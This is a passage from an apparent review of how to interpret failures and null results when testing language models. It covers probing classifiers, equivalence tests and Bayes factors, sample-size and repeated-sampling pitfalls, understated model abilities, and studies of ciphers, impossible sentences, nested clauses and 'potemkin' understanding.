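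In practice the share must be larger, because the formula assumes the best possible classifier. On artificial data, trained classifiers needed a share about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Doubling 0.51 gives more than 1, so 100 texts could be too few in the example even if all of them carried the signal. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, a more complex classifier wouldn't help, because the neutral texts contain no signal.

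They also tested six real models on gender, race, religion and age. When every text mentioned the attribute, the AUC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations. When only 30% of 300 texts mentioned it, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The groups were very far apart, with s between about 8 and 40. The threshold stops depending on s at values that large, but at least 5% to 6% of 300 texts still had to mention the attribute. Words such as "man" and "woman" are easy to detect, and subtler differences in meaning probably have a much smaller s.

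### Form and meaning across layers

Researchers can also use classifiers to compare how well a model's activations separate different properties. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained logistic regressions at every layer of base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They tested form with minimal pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and meaning with pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

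In all six models, the classifiers scored higher on form than on meaning, and they generally came close to their best score at an earlier layer for form than for meaning. A researcher who examined only an early layer would therefore have underestimated how much the model represents about meaning. Chat training hardly changed the classifiers' scores, though it improved the models' answers to prompts about form.

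On syntax, classifiers reading the final layer's activations scored 97%, while the models' answers to metalinguistic prompts scored 56.1%, not far above guessing. He and colleagues suggest that classifiers could serve as a "reliable ground truth" for competence. This gives the classifiers too much credit, because they learned from thousands of labelled sentences, while the prompts gave the models no examples. The classifiers may also have used information in the activations that the models don't use.

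The lower scores on meaning are also hard to interpret. He et al. conclude that the models have a weaker grasp of meaning than of form. But the classifier labels each sentence in a pair separately and must use one direction for all of them. Many agreement errors may leave a similar trace in the activations, whereas whether a whisk adds air and whether a helmet absorbs shocks are separate facts, and a model could encode both without storing "true" in the same way each time. He et al. also acknowledge that their models were small and that their test of meaning covered only four types of relation between concepts.

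To check for shortcuts, the researchers replaced each sentence's activations with a random list of numbers and lowered the score if the classifier still beat chance. This check detects classifiers that score well by recognising repeated sentences. But random numbers carry no information about the words, so it can't show whether the classifier relied on particular words.

### An early null on belief sentences

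*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested GPT-2 XL and BERT-large on referential opacity, where swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. Whether it does depends on the verb. With "believes", it can. Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, because she doesn't know that they are the same person. The same is true of "wants". Someone who knows of Yuri Gagarin only as a neighbour can want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space. With "speaks", the swap doesn't affect whether the sentence is true, since anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos.

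The researchers trained a classifier to predict, from a model's activations for two sentences, whether the sentences were equivalent. They used only facts that the model could complete correctly. On simple sentences the classifier was 100% accurate for both GPT-2 and BERT, but it could do this just by noticing the verb. To block this shortcut, the researchers joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Every sentence now contained both kinds of verb, and the answer depended on which clause had changed. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, compared with 50% for guessing.

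A second test compared how similar the activations were for equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. It found no significant difference in either model, with p-values of 0.64 and 0.45 on one of the statistical tests. The researchers point out that failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't make it true, but they still took the two results as demonstrating that these models couldn't fully emulate the meaning of natural language.

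The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The classifier had to combine two pieces of information, which clause had changed and which verb was in that clause, and a simple classifier can miss a combination even when it can read both parts. The perfect score on simple sentences isn't a suitable positive control, because it shows only that the classifier could detect a verb. The researchers also expected that untrained people would probably call the opaque pairs equivalent.

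Fine-tuning the models themselves on the joined sentences made no difference with 10,000 examples, but with enough examples it raised the classifier's score to nearly 100%. The models may have learned the distinction or found another shortcut. The original null result is still useful as a record of what this classifier couldn't read from two models that are now very old, but it provides little evidence about whether later models can tell what Lois Lane believes.

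### A null that carries weight

A null result is more convincing when the same method succeeds on a closely related model. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed Qwen3.5 0.8B by restricting each weight in its main layers to one of three values. The compressed model got 22.97% right on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options. This score was almost useless as evidence of what the model knew, because the model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions. It might have known many of the answers but been unable to give the right letter.

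Comparing the probabilities of the answers' full text couldn't show what compression destroyed either, because the original model also failed this test. It scored 27.0% and the compressed model scored 27.3%, although the original had scored 44.72% when it answered with letters.

Malik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the correct option from the final layer's activations, using 8,000 questions for training and 14,042 for testing. As a positive control, they first gave it artificial activations with the answer built in, and it scored 100%. It scored about 25% on artificial activations without the answer. On the real activations, it scored 43.76% for the original model and 26.19% for the compressed model, which by then had been fine-tuned further.

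A classifier that had learned only to favour a common letter could score about 26%, though luck alone would rarely produce a score as high as 26.19% on so many questions if guessing earned exactly 25%. The correct answers aren't evenly spread over the four letters. The model that nearly always chose "A" was right about 23% of the time, so the other three letters must average nearly 26%.

Most of the explanations that weaken other null results don't fit this one well. A linear classifier could read many of the original model's answers, so the labels suited this kind of test. The test was large, and every question carried the signal. A measure of variety was slightly higher for the compressed model's activations than for the original's, so they hadn't collapsed into a few directions. Malik and colleagues conclude that much of the specialist knowledge is gone, not just hidden behind the habit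 of answering "A".

The main gap in their evidence is that they tested only the final layer. He and colleagues found that sentences were clearly grouped by type of grammatical error in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, but no longer in the last one. Compression could also have left the answers in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The artificial control doesn't test for this because its answers were linearly readable by design. Running the same classifier, and then a quadratic one, on the earlier layers of both models would show whether any of the missing knowledge had survived there.

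## Statistics of null results and generalisation to other models

Malik and colleagues scored their classifier on 14,042 questions, so luck would rarely move a guesser's score by even one percentage point. Many shallow tests are far smaller. Dentella and colleagues, for example, wrote 40 comprehension questions. On a test of that size, a model that is clearly better than a guesser can still, through bad luck, score no higher than a guesser would.

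### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose a model answers 24 of 40 yes-or-no questions correctly. To test whether this result is significant, we assume that the model is guessing (the null hypothesis) and calculate how often a guesser would do at least this well. That probability, the p-value, is about 0.13. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so this one isn't. But 24 is also the most likely score for a model that gets 60% of such questions right, so the result is consistent with both guessing and a modest ability.

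Even a very high p-value doesn't prove that there is no effect. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, describes many runs of a simulated experiment, each with a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. One run gave a p-value of 0.028 and the next gave 0.817, although only the random sample had changed.

### An interval around P = .087

Dentella and colleagues put the replies of all seven models into one regression. Its intercept measures accuracy on a typical question in log odds, so an accuracy of 50% gives an intercept of zero. The estimated intercept was 0.224 (z = 1.71, P = .087), and they concluded that the models as a group performed at chance.

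An intercept of 0.224 corresponds to an accuracy of 55.6%. The z value is the intercept divided by its standard error, which must therefore be about 0.131. That gives a 95% interval of

0.224 ± 1.96 × 0.131 = −0.033 to 0.481

or about 49% to 62% accuracy. Chance is inside the interval, but only just. The test also looked for a difference in either direction. If the researchers had decided in advance to ask only whether the models beat chance, P would have been about .044, which is significant.

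Showing that a score is close to chance takes a different test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the top of the margin and one to reject effects below the bottom, and both must succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

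Take a margin of 10 percentage points, so that any accuracy from 40% to 60% counts as practically chance. The 90% interval is

0.224 ± 1.645 × 0.131 = 0.009 to 0.439

or 50.2% to 60.8%. The top end is just outside the margin, so the equivalence test narrowly fails. The original two-sided test couldn't reject 50%, and this one can't reject 60%, so the result is inconclusive.

The verdict depends on the margin. The result would have passed with a margin of 15 points and failed badly with one of 5. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing the margin on the smallest difference that would still support the theory, and they want researchers to justify the choice openly. The 10-point margin here is only an illustration, since nobody fixed a margin before the models answered.

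The interval does exclude anything near the 90% that people scored, so the conclusion that these models did worse than people as a group doesn't depend on the claim about chance.

The pooled figure also averages over models that performed very differently. The regression had a term for each question but none for each model, and adding model terms greatly improved the fit (χ² = 202.8 with 6 degrees of freedom). Bard's coefficient corresponds to about 33% accuracy, while GPT-4 scored 83%.

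The reply format also made a large difference. The coefficients of a later regression in the same paper imply that a typical model was about 44% accurate when replies could be any length and about 69% accurate when it had to answer in one word. The near-chance average combines these two formats. Rakshit and colleagues disputed the scoring of the longer replies.

### How large a test needs to be

On 40 yes-or-no questions, a model needs at least 26 correct answers to score significantly above chance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A model with a true accuracy of 65% would reach 26 only about 57% of the time (the test's power).

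A guesser scores below 26 about 96% of the time, and a model that is 65% accurate does so about 43% of the time. A null result is therefore 2.2 times as likely from the guesser as from the model, which raises a prior probability of 0.5 that the ability is absent to about 0.69. The tester needs about 70 questions to detect the 65% model 80% of the time, and about 620 to detect a 55% model at the same rate.

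Comparing two models or two conditions can take even more questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which two models' scores on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. By his formula, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power then takes about 730 questions. (Miller's own figure is 969, because he took the variance to be 1/9 when his example gives 1/12.) That number is enough only if both models answer the same questions and the researcher analyses the difference on each one. This pairing removes some of the noise from questions being easy or hard for both models, and in this example it halves the variance. A researcher who reports no difference between two conditions should therefore use matched items if possible.

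A null result can be informative if the test is large enough. In *Making 'null effects' informative*, Harms and Lakens (2018) give the invented example of a study of meditation for back pain with 664 patients. The two groups' average changes differed by 1.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, with a p-value of .101. Patients start to notice a difference at about 9 millimetres, so they used that as the margin for an equivalence test, which the result passed easily. The p-value of .101 is close to the .087 in the comprehension study, but the back pain data rule out any effect that patients would care about.

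Power calculations have to use the smallest effect that would matter. Dienes warns against calculating power afterwards from the effect the study found, because that only restates the p-value.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor, B, compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

B = P(data | ability present) / P(data | guessing)

This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a value below 1 favours guessing. Dienes follows a common convention that a value above 3 is substantial evidence for the effect and a value below 1/3 is substantial evidence against it. Values in between don't distinguish the two hypotheses well.

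To calculate B, the researcher has to predict what score the ability would produce. The table shows two such predictions for a test with 40 yes-or-no questions. In one, a model with the ability is right 65% of the time. In the other, its accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

| Correct answers out of 40 | One-sided p-value | B if ability means 65% | B if ability means 50% to 100% |
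|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 23 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.077 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 26 | 0.040 | 6.2 | 2.2 |

The scores of 20, 23 and 25 are all non-significant, but they support different conclusions. A score of 20 is good evidence of guessing, whether the theory says that a model with the ability is right about 65% of the time or predicts something vaguer. A score of 23 is inconclusive. A score of 25 is evidence for the ability if the theory predicts about 65%, but it is inconclusive if the theory is vaguer, because a theory that allows almost any score gains less support from any particular one.

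The pooled result from the comprehension study is also inconclusive by this measure. B is about 0.6 if a group with the ability could have any accuracy from chance up to the human accuracy of 90%, with all values equally likely on the log-odds scale. B is about 1.6 if the range stops at 70%.

Bayes factors and power can lead to different conclusions about the same study. Dienes and Mclatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, describe a high-powered test whose non-significant result was hardly evidence for the null hypothesis, and a low-powered test whose result was substantial evidence for it. Power describes how a test would perform over many runs, whereas a Bayes factor is calculated from the data actually collected.

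### "No effect" in published papers

Animal cognition researchers face much the same problem as researchers who test language models. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, a survey of scientists in the field, respondents often said that negative results are hard to interpret because an animal can fail a task for many reasons.

Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined how 283 articles described non-significant results. They counted a statement as "No Effect" if it said or implied that there was no difference, rather than no significant difference. Under their rules, "performed at chance levels" counts as "No Effect", while "did not perform significantly above chance" is correct.

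Of the 44 titles that mentioned a non-significant result, 37 used "No Effect" wording, as did 63% of such statements in abstracts and 41% in results sections. When the results section had the correct wording, the abstract still used "No Effect" wording 56% of the time. Farrar and colleagues suspect that word limits and the appeal of bolder claims contribute to this. They also acknowledge that some scientists may use "no difference" as shorthand and understand what the test showed.

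Psychologists also often misread null results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, checked the discussion sections of 599 articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect.

Some of those conclusions could still be right, but reanalyses in other fields suggest that the evidence is usually weak. Brydges and Bielak (2019), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Evidence in Support of the Null Hypothesis*, calculated Bayes factors for 195 non-significant tests in the psychology of ageing, and fewer than 8% gave strong support to the null hypothesis. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* covers 55 non-significant effects. Eleven had a Bayes factor below 1/3, which supports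 the null hypothesis, and 42 were inconclusive, 26 of them leaning towards the treatment having an effect. Neither survey covers papers on language models, so they can't show how common the mistake is in that field.

### When every answer is wrong

On an open question, a guesser almost never hits the right answer, so a null result is often a score of zero. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion a from n questions is

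√(a(1 − a) / n)

If the model gets no answers right, a and the standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width, as if the tester had proved that the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this problem and recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

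For a score of zero, the upper bound is easy to work out. A model with true accuracy a gets 40 independent questions wrong with probability (1 − a)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The data are therefore compatible with an accuracy of up to about 7%. With 0 correct answers out of 10, the upper bound is 26%, and with 0 out of 300 it is 1%.

This bound quantifies Gwern's slogan that sampling can't prove absence. The tester can't show that the model never succeeds, but can show that it rarely does on questions of this kind, with this prompt and these settings. The bound doesn't limit how often the model might succeed with a better prompt.

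On yes-or-no questions, 0 of 40 would be a very different result, because guessing would get about 20 right. A model that got every question wrong must be telling the two kinds of question apart and giving each the wrong label.

### Asking the same question again

Testers can collect thousands of replies from a language model in an afternoon. The comprehension study's abstract reports 26,680 data points, although the counts in its methods section add up to 25,680. All of them concern the same 40 questions, ten of each of four types.

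Repeating a question shows how reliably the model answers it, but not how well the model would answer other questions. At temperature zero the repeats add no information, but *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out that counting them as independent can make the p-value arbitrarily small. If the model that got 24 of 40 right gives the same answers in ten runs, treating the result as 240 correct out of 400 independent answers lowers the p-value from 0.13 to about 0.00004.

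At higher temperatures, repeating does help, up to a point. If each of n questions is asked K times, Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

variance = (V + W / K) / n

V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W measures how much its answers to a single question vary. Increasing K, the number of times the tester asks each question, shrinks only W / K. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. With 40 such questions, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points if the tester asks each question once and 4.6 if the tester asks each 100 times. Treating the 4,000 replies as independent would give 0.8, which is nearly six times too small.

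Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to reduce the noise. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would do so 40% of the time always gets it wrong. This triples V in the same example. Miller recommends using the probabilities of the answers where possible, which removes the sampling noise without changing the model's behaviour.

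Different questions can also be too similar to count as independent. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for this similarity. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), a study of whether models share human illusions about time, has 6,684 pairs of scenarios built from 115 templates. It follows Miller's advice and clusters its standard errors by template.

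Dentella and colleagues avoided the worst of these errors. Their regression has a term for each question, so the repeated replies don't make its interval far too narrow.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance to evaluators written for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second has a wider uncertainty interval. According to NIST's announcement of the guidance, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

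In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a test's power and warns that a poorly chosen prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. The guidance does not cover how to interpret the results, which is where most mistakes with null results occur.

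### From the models tested to other models

Testing a model on more questions doesn't show how other models would perform. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated replies from one model aren't like replies from different people, because they all come from the same network. The comprehension study therefore provides only seven observations, one per model, for generalising to language models at large, with accuracies from about 33% to 83%. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval for mean accuracy across models of at least 14 percentage points either side of the estimate.

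Even that interval assumes that the seven models are a random sample of some larger group, but they are well-known systems, and some came from the same developer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that studies with very few models describe only the models they tested.

The problem gets worse over time because the models people use keep changing. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which researchers made language technology sound less capable than it was. One case concerns a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in the SQuAD reading benchmark. The score of the best system they tested fell from 81 to 39 on the harder of two versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version, but a prize-winning paper in 2020 still cited the experiment as evidence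 about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later that year.

A model's failure on a test may not generalise to later models with a similar design. The Winograd test asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." BERT, from 2018, scored slightly below chance on a version of this test, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model with a very similar design, scored 96%. BERT's failure was real, but it did not show a limit of that kind of model. Bowman notes that researchers could usually have run their BERT experiments on DeBERTa without changing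 the method.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to study older models, such as wanting to reproduce an earlier effect or needing activations that the developers of the leading models don't release. These reasons don't justify describing the result as a fact about current systems.

Bowman found a related problem in how researchers cite Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. He accepts the argument if meaning is defined as connecting language to something outside it. But some papers cite it as if it were an experiment showing that particular models do badly on particular tasks. One used it to motivate a new training technique that still relied only on text, even though the argument, if sound, implies that no such technique could teach a model meaning.

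### Questions chosen because a model failed them

For some benchmarks, people write questions while interacting with a model, and the designers keep the ones it gets wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but as Bowman explains, we can learn almost nothing about how capable that model is from its score on the finished test.

Suppose a model answers 95% of all suitable questions correctly and always gives the same answer to the same question. A tester who keeps only the questions it gets wrong can build a test of any length on which it scores zero. Another model with similar weaknesses will also do badly. The method would work on people too. Annotators often disagree about language for legitimate reasons, so the tester could select the questions on which a careful person disagreed with the majority, and that person would score zero.

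Readers can easily miss this if a paper reports only the score. Bowman cites a paper that used such a benchmark to claim that language models ignore negation. He also criticises Bender and colleagues (2021), who cited results on a filtered test set to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on language models. The test set's designers had used weaker models to decide which questions to remove, which can also distort the scores.

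Something similar happens online. People shared the car wash question because models failed it, and they rarely share easy questions that models answer correctly. A collection of such failures is evidence that they occur, but we can't use it to estimate how often.

If a failure came from an unlucky sample, the model will often answer correctly when someone asks again in a new conversation. A tester can therefore rerun the selected questions to see how many failures were due to luck. To estimate how often the model fails, the tester also needs new questions, written without checking the model's answers first.

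### Why understating ability does harm

Bowman agrees that exaggerating what models can do is a serious problem. But he worries that researchers often correct it by making false claims that understate models' abilities, and that reviewers accept these claims because they sound modest.

When researchers exaggerate the failures of language models, they spend time on problems that newer models no longer have. They also lose credibility with the people who run these systems. Suppose a company finds that a model works well for screening job applications. If researchers tell the company that the model doesn't understand language, it has reason to doubt them. It may then also ignore their warning that the model discriminates against some applicants, and if the warning is true, those applicants will be harmed.

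Bowman also argues that governments and researchers need time to prepare for future systems that could disrupt jobs, spread misinformation or, on some views, threaten human survival. They are less likely to prepare if experts keep telling them that the technology barely works.

These arguments are plausible, but Bowman offers no data on how companies or governments react to negative claims. Apart from the two samples of conference papers, he chose his examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. The case for accurate reporting doesn't depend on these arguments, since a false claim about a model's limits is a mistake whatever its consequences.

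He proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He doesn't ask the same of people who report successes. Developers try to preserve successes in the next model and to remove failures, so a reported failure is more likely than a reported success to be out of date.

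Several recent papers would have benefited from this rule. Dentella and colleagues tested their models between December 2023 and February 2024 and drew a conclusion about "current AI models" that was reasonable for only a few months. In 2026, Moskvina and colleagues, and Patel and colleagues in their Stroop study, also drew general conclusions mainly from models that were no longer the best available. These cases are too few to show whether the habit has become more or less common since 2021, but it clearly hasn't disappeared.

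## Failures that count against understanding

A failure can be recent, accurately reported and too large to be luck, and still be weak evidence about meaning, as most failures to count letters are. It becomes stronger evidence against understanding as more of these conditions hold:

- The task requires the meaning in question, and little else.
- The model passes a matched control, a task with the same other demands.
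- The errors follow a pattern that a rival strategy predicts, meaning some way of answering that doesn't use the meaning.
- The failure survives changes of wording and format.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model understands "after". The model reads "Ann ate after Bob ate" and has to say who ate first. As a control, it answers the same question about "Bob ate, then Ann ate". If it gets the control right but answers "Ann" to the original, the names and the question aren't the problem. If it also gets "Ann ate before Bob ate" right, it may be naming whoever comes first in the sentence. If it makes the same mistake when asked to list the meals in order, the question's format is unlikely to be the cause.

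The control and the rewordings make it less likely that a system with the ability would have failed, so the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. The error pattern matters because it can explain the model's successes as well as its failures. For example, a model that names the first person mentioned will get many questions about "before" right without understanding the word.

### A cipher that requires no meaning

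In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a strong control and predicted the errors in advance, although most of their tasks didn't depend on meaning. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words.

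McCoy and colleagues expected this because language models learn by predicting text. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor makes an imperfect decoder favour common text, but it doesn't affect a perfect one, because only one output fits the input. In one message, for example, the correct output was that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". If its reading of the letters favoured "chanted" by 3 to 1, but "changed" was ten times as probable in that sentence, "changed" would be about 3.3 times as probable overall.

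The control was a different shift. Moving letters 12 places is no harder than moving them 13, but people online use a shift of 13 over 100 times as often, mainly to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3% with any other. It could evidently follow the instructions, so its failure on the rare shifts is good evidence that it hadn't learned a general method of decoding.

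Like a failure to count letters, this failure is weak evidence about meaning. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some versions of the task are harder for models than others, not that models can't do it. That is why they could use simple prompts for both the harder and easier versions.

GPT-4's scores are now dated, but a newer model shows the same pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable, and wrote more tokens of reasoning for the improbable ones. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that when models write out their steps on these ciphers, they show signs of real reasoning as well as memorisation and a bias towards probable text.

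### Unlikely and impossible sentences

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested something closer to meaning: whether models separate events that are merely unlikely from events that can't happen. They compared sentences that differ in one word, such as these endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …":

| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
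|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The hardest comparison was between a possible sentence with an ending unrelated to its topic and an impossible sentence with a related ending. In one pair, a cure was discovered by either a "guest" or "medication". On 154 such pairs in English, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Models trained on Mandarin did no better on 57 Mandarin pairs, such as one in which a student either "hung" or "baffled" a maths problem.

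Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Scores on this comparison never rose above chance, and if anything the larger models got worse, while scores on the other comparisons generally rose as training went on.

The other comparisons are a good control because the models could usually tell a typical event from an impossible one in the same format. The errors also fit a rival strategy of favouring words related to the topic. Models did worse when the impossible word was more closely related to its sentence, and when the possible word was less closely related. Word frequency had a separate effect, which Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound.

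Probability may not be a fair measure of possibility. A language model estimates what people will write, and people write some false or garbled sentences more often than they describe very odd events. Suppose one writer in a million ends the sentence with "guest", while one in 100,000 ends it with "medication" through a slip or a figure of speech. A perfect predictor of text would then make "medication" ten times as probable as "guest", even if it also represented that medication can't discover anything.

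Related words can also influence people's expectations, even when those words don't fit the sentence. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about someone visiting an art museum and "waiting in a long …". Neither "painting" nor "toothbrush" makes sense there, but readers anticipated "painting" more strongly. People rate impossible sentences as less plausible than unlikely ones, but a rating is a considered judgement, and the models weren't asked to make one. Michaelov and colleagues measured only the probabilities that base models assigned, because they wanted to know whether models use world knowledge in prediction, not whether they can answer questions about it.

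Their result is therefore good evidence that relatedness can outweigh possibility in what base models predict, but weak evidence that a chat model would say medication can discover a cure. The result also weakens earlier evidence in the models' favour. Leivada and colleagues found that models gave very low probabilities to sentences like the one about a glass of cold laptops, but laptops are both impossible to drink and unrelated to drinking, so the low probabilities may reflect only the unrelatedness.

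A better test of possibility compares endings that are about equally related to the story. In a study by Jones and colleagues that Michaelov and colleagues summarise, a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with either leaves or water. GPT-3 gave possible endings, such as leaves, higher probabilities on average, but BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, didn't do so consistently.

### Plausible and implausible nested clauses

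In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models comprehension questions instead of measuring probabilities. The test sentences have one to six nested clauses, and "The cat that the dog chased meowed" is an example with one. Half the sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same structure but give each character someone else's typical actions, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that works out who did what from the structure should do equally well on both.

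Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% correct with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses. From three onwards, the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap grew to over 9 percentage points on average.

The paper also reports a median gap of 26.8 points between Claude's scores on plausible and implausible sentences. Claude's published scores imply an average gap of only about 7.7 points, so the median probably counts gaps in either direction as positive. The models did better on plausible sentences when asked "What did X do?" (78.8% versus 51.2%), but better on implausible ones when asked "What is the consequence of X's involvement?" (20.4% versus 14.8%).

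The question about consequences is a poor test of understanding. After "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the expected answer for the dog is "none", but a reader who understood the sentence perfectly might mention the barking. The basic questions about what someone did and who did it to whom are much clearer. Claude's scores on those were as follows.

| Nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
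|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Claude could answer questions of this form, but without reasoning, it did far worse as the structure got harder when the more plausible answer was wrong. That looks like a clear failure to use structure, but it nearly disappeared when Claude could write out its reasoning, so it doesn't show that Claude was unable to interpret such sentences.

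The other two models gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. In one case, Gemini's reasoning led it to answer that no one had read the mailman his rights, although the sentence said the teacher had. Reasoning also made some answers worse. DeepSeek and Claude both correctly counted four characters in a sentence, then reasoned their way to a wrong answer.

The implausible sentences also contain more two-word verbs than the plausible ones, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". These verbs make it harder to see where one verb ends and the next begins, which could lower scores even for a system that ignored plausibility.

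Madhusudan and colleagues say that people, unlike models, showed no consistent effect of plausibility. Their evidence is a pilot with 24 volunteers, three for each of eight sentences. Each human score is based on only 18 answers, so the variation in scores could easily be due to chance.

A model also needs some knowledge of what mailmen and waiters do to favour the plausible reading. So the errors count against the ability to combine word meanings according to sentence structure, under something like time pressure, and not against knowledge of the words.

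### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

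"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still answered the classification questions wrongly 27.5% of the time, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. The failure rate was 0.40 for both producing and editing.

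Mancoridis and colleagues explain formally why a short test works for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" S is a minimal set of questions such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

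Some people think a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. They will define it wrongly and misjudge haikus in the same predictable way. People misunderstand the concept in only a few ways, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can also recognise and write haikus. A model might misunderstand it in ways that no person does, so it could define a haiku correctly and still have the concept wrong.

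The same point weakens some inferences from failure. In the formal model, any wrong answer from a person or a machine shows that f differs from f*. But we usually want to draw the much stronger conclusion that the person will also get related questions wrong. That inference also depends on people having only certain kinds of misunderstanding.

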